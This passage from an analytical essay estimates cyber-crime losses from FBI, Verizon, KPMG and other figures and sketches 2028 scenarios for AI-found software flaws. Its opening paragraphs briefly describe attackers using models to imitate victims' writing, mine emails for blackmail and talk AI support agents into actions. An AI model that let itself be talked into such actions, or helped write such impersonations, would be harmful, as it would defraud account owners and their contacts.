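Manipulating people has no comparable barrier. The Twitter attackers had to telephone employees one at a time and sound convincing, and AI-generated voices make both easier. A scammer with a stolen account can have a model read the owner's old messages and write to each friend in the owner's style. Carlini and colleagues similarly had a model search the Enron emails for blackmail material. Most people would find the imitated messages far harder to spot than a badly written plea for money.

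Text that is easy to produce does not bring an audience. A new fake account has no followers or friends who trust it, and a thousand such accounts may mostly talk to each other. A stolen account comes with both, so software attacks and manipulation work better together. A software flaw could still cause the most harm in a single event, because only a flaw could give someone millions of trusted accounts on the same day. Such events have been rare and companies have stopped them within days, while manipulation continues all year.

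AI support agents could make software flaws harder to separate from deception, since an attacker can try to talk an agent into an action that its software then carries out. After the Instagram thefts, Meta paused one experiment with a password chatbot but left its other AI support products running, according to documents that Isaac and Tan saw. In the same weeks, it began offering businesses their own agents on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that take bookings and complete transactions.

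## How much could losses grow?

Victims report losing far more money online to deception than to software flaws. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints, with total losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% in a year. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classes about 85% of those losses, $17.7 billion, as fraud.

| Type of crime | Reported loss in 2025 | Share of total |
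|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | 41% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | 15% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | 10% |
| Other fraud | $3.87 billion | 19% |
| Personal data breaches | $1.31 billion | 6% |
| Data breaches at organisations | $0.44 billion | 2% |
| Ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps | $0.08 billion | 0.4% |
| Phishing, harassment, threats and "other" | $0.77 billion | 4% |
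| No type listed | $0.58 billion | 3% |

A business email compromise tricks a company into paying a criminal, often with a message that seems to come from a boss or a supplier. A SIM swap moves a victim's phone number to the thief's phone. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that one person controls. The last row is the difference between the FBI's total and the sum of its 26 crime types, and covers about 240,000 complaints.

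The 85% figure does not cleanly separate fraud from hacking. The FBI counts business email compromise as fraud, although criminals sometimes break into a computer to reach the email account. A personal data breach can be a leak with no break-in. The FBI's narrowest group, which it calls cyber threats, covers data breaches at organisations, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps. Victims of these five reported losing $518 million, or 2.5% of the total.

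The FBI ties $893 million of reported losses to AI, about 4% of the total. It counts any complaint that mentions AI. Of that money, $632 million was lost to investment fraud, where criminals use fake videos of celebrities and generate thousands of conversations with possible victims. The five cyber threats account for only $6.3 million of the AI losses, and ransomware for none. These figures are poor evidence about AI-assisted hacking because, while someone who watched a fake video may suspect AI, a company whose server was broken into can't see whether an AI model found the flaw.

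Reported losses from data breaches at organisations fell from $534 million in 2023 to $435 million in 2025, while losses from investment fraud rose from $4.57 billion to $8.65 billion. This fits the view that the availability of software flaws is not what limits harm. But the figures end before the strongest models of 2026 were released, and a few large complaints can change the total for a small category. For example, malware losses rose fourteenfold in 2025 while the number of malware complaints only doubled.

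### What the total leaves out

The FBI counts only what people report to it, and an unknown number of victims never report, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. The count is also mostly American, with complaints from abroad accounting for almost $1.6 billion, less than 8% of the total. Only 4,106 complaints came from Britain, although 43% of British businesses, or more than 600,000, reported a breach or attack in a single year, according to the British science and technology department's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025).

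The largest gap is in ransomware. The FBI's 3,611 complaints add up to $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each. The FBI explains that this normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and the bill for outside help. Some victims report no loss at all, and the figure also leaves out attacks that victims reported directly to a local FBI office. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives a way to check it. In Verizon's data 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment among those who did was $139,875. If the other 31% of the FBI's complainants had paid that amount, the ransoms alone would come to:

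3,611 × 0.31 × $139,875 ≈ $157 million

That is nearly five times the reported loss, before counting a single day's closure. (This 31% has nothing to do with the share of breaches that begin with a software flaw, which happens to be the same number.)

The fraud figures are probably more accurate, because victims usually know how much they sent. Some of that money also comes back. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team asked banks to stop transfers in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze 58% of the $1.16 billion involved. A factory that stands idle for a week has no similar way to recover its loss.

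### What a whole economy loses

National estimates are meant to include costs that victims don't report. KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), which the accounting firm wrote for the British government, estimates that significant attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. KPMG calls an attack significant if it succeeds and costs at least £500. The total is the number of such attacks multiplied by an average cost of £194,729, which implies about 75,500 attacks a year. The number of attacks comes from a British government survey, and the average cost comes mostly from American incidents collected by Cyentia, a research company.

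If American businesses lost the same share of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion, they would lose $150 billion a year. That is nearly 50 times the $3.2 billion that victims reported to the FBI from crimes other than fraud. The two figures cover different crimes, and scams make up 18% of the cost in Cyentia's data, but without scams the estimate would still be nearly 40 times the FBI figure.

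However, KPMG uses the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* costs together and takes the *n*th root, so a few enormous losses have little effect on it. This describes a typical attack well, but multiplying it by the number of attacks can greatly underestimate total losses. Suppose nine attacks cost £100,000 each and a tenth costs £100 million. The geometric mean is about £200,000, close to KPMG's figure. Multiplying it by ten attacks gives £2 million, but the victims lost £100.9 million.

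Real costs seem to be about that uneven. For manufacturing, KPMG gives a geometric mean of £330,406 but says one attack in twenty costs £76 million or more. Those attacks alone would raise the arithmetic mean to at least 0.05 × £76 million = £3.8 million, more than eleven times the geometric mean. If the ratio were the same in every sector, the national cost would be over £160 billion, or more than 5% of GDP.

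That is hard to believe. More likely, the two halves of KPMG's calculation cover different kinds of attack. American law requires companies to disclose serious incidents, so Cyentia's data probably contains too many large ones, while the British survey counts anything above £500. The geometric mean makes the total too low, the mismatch makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger. KPMG calls the result indicative only.

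*The true cost of cyber attacks*, from the security software company ESET, puts the cost to British businesses at £64 billion a year, more than four times KPMG's estimate. It is based on a survey, and surveys are unreliable for measuring rare, large losses. DSIT's figures imply that Britain has about 1.4 million businesses, so in a survey of 1,000 firms each answer would represent 1,400. One reported loss of £10 million would add £14 billion to the national total, nearly as much as KPMG's whole estimate, even if the respondent had misplaced a decimal point. A survey that reached none of the worst-hit firms would miss the largest losses. KPMG decided against using the government's own survey for costs partly for this reason.

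Global estimates apply such methods to many more countries with worse data, and some run into the trillions of dollars. At Britain's rate of 0.5%, a world economy of about $115 trillion would lose about $575 billion a year. A loss of $10 trillion would be nearly 9% of world output, more than 17 times the British rate. Either Britain is extraordinarily well protected or that estimate counts much more than the damage attacks do, so it is not a sound baseline for measuring growth.

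### How much begins with a software flaw?

No one publishes the money lost to attacks that began with a software flaw. The best available shortcut combines the FBI's dollars with Verizon's breaches. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and the FBI recorded $3.18 billion of losses outside fraud:

$3.18 billion × 0.31 ≈ $1 billion

This is about 5% of all the losses reported to the FBI. It is an order of magnitude at best, because the two numbers measure different things:

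- The 31% is a share of breaches, and the FBI's figure is money. A flaw may lead to cheaper or more expensive breaches than a stolen password does.
- Verizon based the 31% on 19,905 breaches of organisations around the world. Many of the FBI's complainants are individuals.
- Verizon counts a breach only if someone outside obtained data, so an attack that merely shuts a company down does not qualify.
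- The FBI's $3.18 billion includes $37 million from harassment and threats, and $582 million with no listed type.

The choice of starting figure alone moves the answer by a factor of twelve:

| Losses included | Amount | 31% of it |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI's five cyber threats | $0.52 billion | $0.16 billion |
| Everything outside fraud | $3.18 billion | $0.99 billion |
| Everything outside fraud, plus business email compromise | $6.23 billion | $1.93 billion |

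The relative cost of each kind of breach matters almost as much. If a breach that begins with a flaw costs *k* times as much as any other, then:

share of losses due to flaws = 0.31*k* / (0.31*k* + 0.69)

When *k* is 1, the share is 31%. If breaches caused by flaws cost three times as much as other breaches, the share rises to 57%, or $1.8 billion of the $3.18 billion. If they cost a third as much, it falls to 13%, or about $400 million.

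Some losses that the FBI classes as fraud also begin with a data breach. Research by Frontier Economics, which DSIT summarises, estimates that data breaches in 2023 led to fraud against 437,000 people in Britain, and that such cases account for about 8% of the country's annual fraud costs. If the same share applied to the fraud in the FBI's figures, breaches would have led to $1.4 billion of it, including perhaps $440 million from breaches that exploited software flaws. That would raise the estimate of $1 billion by nearly half, but the total would still be a small fraction of the money lost to deception.

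KPMG's figures give a higher estimate for Britain. Break-ins and ransomware make up 67% of the cost in Cyentia's data, so they would account for about £9.9 billion of the £14.7 billion. If 31% of that began with a flaw, flaws cost British businesses about £3 billion a year, more than the equivalent figure for the United States. The gap mostly reflects how little of the cost of a break-in is reported to the FBI, since Britain surely isn't hit harder than an economy many times its size.

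### The costliest single events

A single attack on one company can cost more than any of these estimates of a year's losses from software flaws in the FBI's data. In late August 2025 attackers broke into Jaguar Land Rover's systems. The company halted production at its British factories for five weeks from 1 September, and observers did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost at £1.9 billion and rated the attack three on its five-point severity scale. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations.

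Wells (2025) gives the centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and says the cost could be higher if the attack had affected the systems that run the factories. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the estimate includes lost production, the rebuilding of computer systems and interruptions at suppliers, which the FBI's ransomware figure leaves out. At $1.33 to the pound, £1.9 billion is about $2.5 billion, nearly 80 times all the ransomware losses reported to the FBI that year.

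*Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the attack cost the company £1.9 billion, but the centre's estimate is for the whole economy. RUSI also reports that the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan and that the Bank of England thought the attack had contributed to slower growth.

Jaguar Land Rover's attackers may not have needed a software flaw. Computer Weekly links the attack to a loose group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. According to Help Net Security, Lapsus$ and Shiny Hunters, two groups with similar names, popularized phoning staff and talking them into giving access. The losses depended less on how the attackers got in than on how much of the business stopped once the company shut its systems down. That depends on network segmentation and on whether a factory can keep working without its office network.

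The other large figures are a theft and some scenarios that KPMG modelled for the British government, which show how cost depends on what stops:

| Event | Estimated cost | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | The company and the wider British economy |
| Theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Stolen cryptocurrency |
| Week-long failure of the British rail network (hypothetical) | £1.8 billion | Railway's costs, delays and lost output |
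| Three days without online banking (hypothetical) | £5.5 million to £231 million | Customers only |
| Attack on a major hospital (modelled) | £11 million | Patients only |

The FBI blames North Korea for the $1.5 billion Bybit theft. The losses reported under the FBI's five cyber threats can't include the theft, because each is well below $1.5 billion. The complaint figures therefore miss a crime almost three times as large as all five combined. In the railway scenario, the attack costs the rail operator £123 million, delays cost passengers £281 million, and the rest of the economy loses £1.4 billion in output. An estimate that counted only the victim's own costs would miss 93% of the damage.

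Accidents can do the same kind of harm. Accidental system failures make up 0.3% of the incidents in Cyentia's data but 1.8% of the cost, so their average cost is about six times the overall average. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was one such failure.

### Why an average hides the worst year

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of being attacked in a given year, and an attack costs a firm £1 million. Together they lose an average of £100 million a year. If the attacks are independent, the total falls between about £80 million and £120 million in 19 years out of 20. Suppose instead that all the firms run the same program, and the 1% is the chance that someone exploits a flaw in it to attack them all at once. The average is still £100 million a year, but the firms lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £10 billion in the other.

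An insurer who looked at ten quiet years would see no difference between a safe program and the shared one. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence. IC3 has been collecting complaints for 25 years. If a disaster had an 11% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 25 years without one:

(1 − 0.113)^25 ≈ 0.05

Even a perfect 25-year record can't rule out an event that happens about once every nine years. The real record is weaker evidence, because the software in use has changed almost completely since 2000 and AI models that write exploits are new.

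Most real risks fall between those of the two kinds of firm in this example. With the PHP flaws, attackers had to adapt the exploit to each server, which kept the websites' risks partly independent. AI that adapts exploits quickly makes the risk more like a shared one, even if the number of flaws stays the same.

Some things still limit a shared failure. Owners patch at different speeds, and most of the React flaw's targets were no longer vulnerable within days. A criminal who attacks everyone at once also draws the attention of police and security companies everywhere. As Mandia argues, a sensible attacker wouldn't use their best weapon on everything. None of this protects against an accident or an attacker whose goal is disruption.

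### Low, middle and high cases

These three cases run to 2028 and start from the rough estimates above that flaws now cause $1 billion a year in reported American losses and cost British businesses £3 billion a year. The assumptions are mine, but they follow from the three views of what AI changes. In every case, fraud and other online crime keep growing at their 2025 rate of 26% a year, which doubles them in three years.

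**The low case** assumes that software makers use AI to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, halving losses from flaws. The fixes must also reach users, which was the weak point at Project Glasswing. Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43.

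**The middle case** assumes that losses from flaws double, growing at the same rate as everything else. This fits the view that flaws are not what limits losses, which Verizon's evidence from 2025 supports. Most of the malware that criminals built with AI used well-known techniques, and less than 2.5% used rare ones.

**The high case** assumes that break-ins through flaws become ten times as common but cost half as much on average, so losses from flaws rise fivefold. The average cost falls because cheap exploits make smaller victims worth attacking, and KPMG's average loss for the smallest firms is about a fifth of that for large ones. This case fits the view that attackers gain, but it is far above the recent trend, in which counts of exploited flaws have been growing by tens of percent. It becomes plausible if open-weight models become able to adapt exploits to each target, as the best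 commercial models already can.

| | Now | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from flaws reported to the FBI | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| All losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | $40 billion | $42 billion | $45 billion |
| Losses from flaws, British businesses | £3 billion | £1.5 billion | £6 billion | £15 billion |
| The same, in a year with a shared failure | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated | £110 billion |

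The FBI's total would be only about 11% higher in the high case than in the low one, although losses from software flaws differ by a factor of ten. Uncertainty about fraud is larger than that 11% gap. Reported losses grew by about 38% a year between 2020 and 2025, and if fraud kept growing at that pace, it alone would add another $11 billion by 2028. Losses from data breaches, ransomware and malware, along with the costs of individual large attacks, would therefore be a better guide than the total to which case is happening.

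The shared-failure scenario assumes that one flaw does to 50 companies what happened to Jaguar Land Rover, at £1.9 billion each. The total is £95 billion, about 3% of British GDP, on top of the £15 billion. If the chance of such a failure is 2% a year, it adds only £1.9 billion to the annual average. An average of about £17 billion would look bad but manageable, and the country would have no warning of the year that cost £110 billion. The number of companies is the weakest assumption. Companies with the same suppliers would share some of the cost, and one common cause might be quicker to repair than 50 separate ones. But the loss of a bank or a port could spread much further than the loss of a carmaker.

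I think the middle case is the most likely for reported losses, because it fits the record up to 2025. I hold this view only weakly, because that record predates the AI models of 2026. I would expect the high case sooner for small organisations that run obscure software than for large companies with security teams. A single failure could affect many organisations at once in any of the three cases, since this doesn't require an attacker, as the CrowdStrike crash showed.

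### Harm that money does not measure

Financial losses can be a poor measure of harm. In 2025, people under 20 sent the FBI 11,316 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate pictures. Their reported losses came to $1.3 million, or about $115 per report, so these cases rank near the bottom of a table sorted by losses.

The attacks on cars described earlier have the same problem. If an attacker stranded 950,000 parked cars, and each repair cost the $500 that Harman estimated for a recall, the total would be $475 million, less than a fifth of the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. If 5,000 moving cars lost power instead, and one in a hundred of these failures killed somebody, 50 people would die. Valuing each death at $10 million gives $500 million, almost the same as for the parked cars. By this method, the deaths of all 200 people on an airliner would come to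 $2 billion, which is still less than the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack, which stopped production for five weeks.

Loss figures already miss some of the harm from attacks that affect hospitals. According to DSIT, an attack on a supplier to several NHS organisations disrupted more than 10,000 appointments and thousands of procedures. A delayed operation costs a hospital little, but it may do the patient serious harm that no loss figure includes. Spyware on an activist's phone can likewise lead to an arrest without adding anything to the FBI's loss figures.

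Past losses are also a poor guide to what a hostile state or a terrorist might do, since neither needs to profit from an attack. Of the three cases, only the high one has assumptions that explain a higher risk of deaths, because it makes exploits cheap for people with motives other than profit. The number of deaths would depend on whether attackers can reach brakes, flight controls and hospital equipment, which cannot be determined from past losses.
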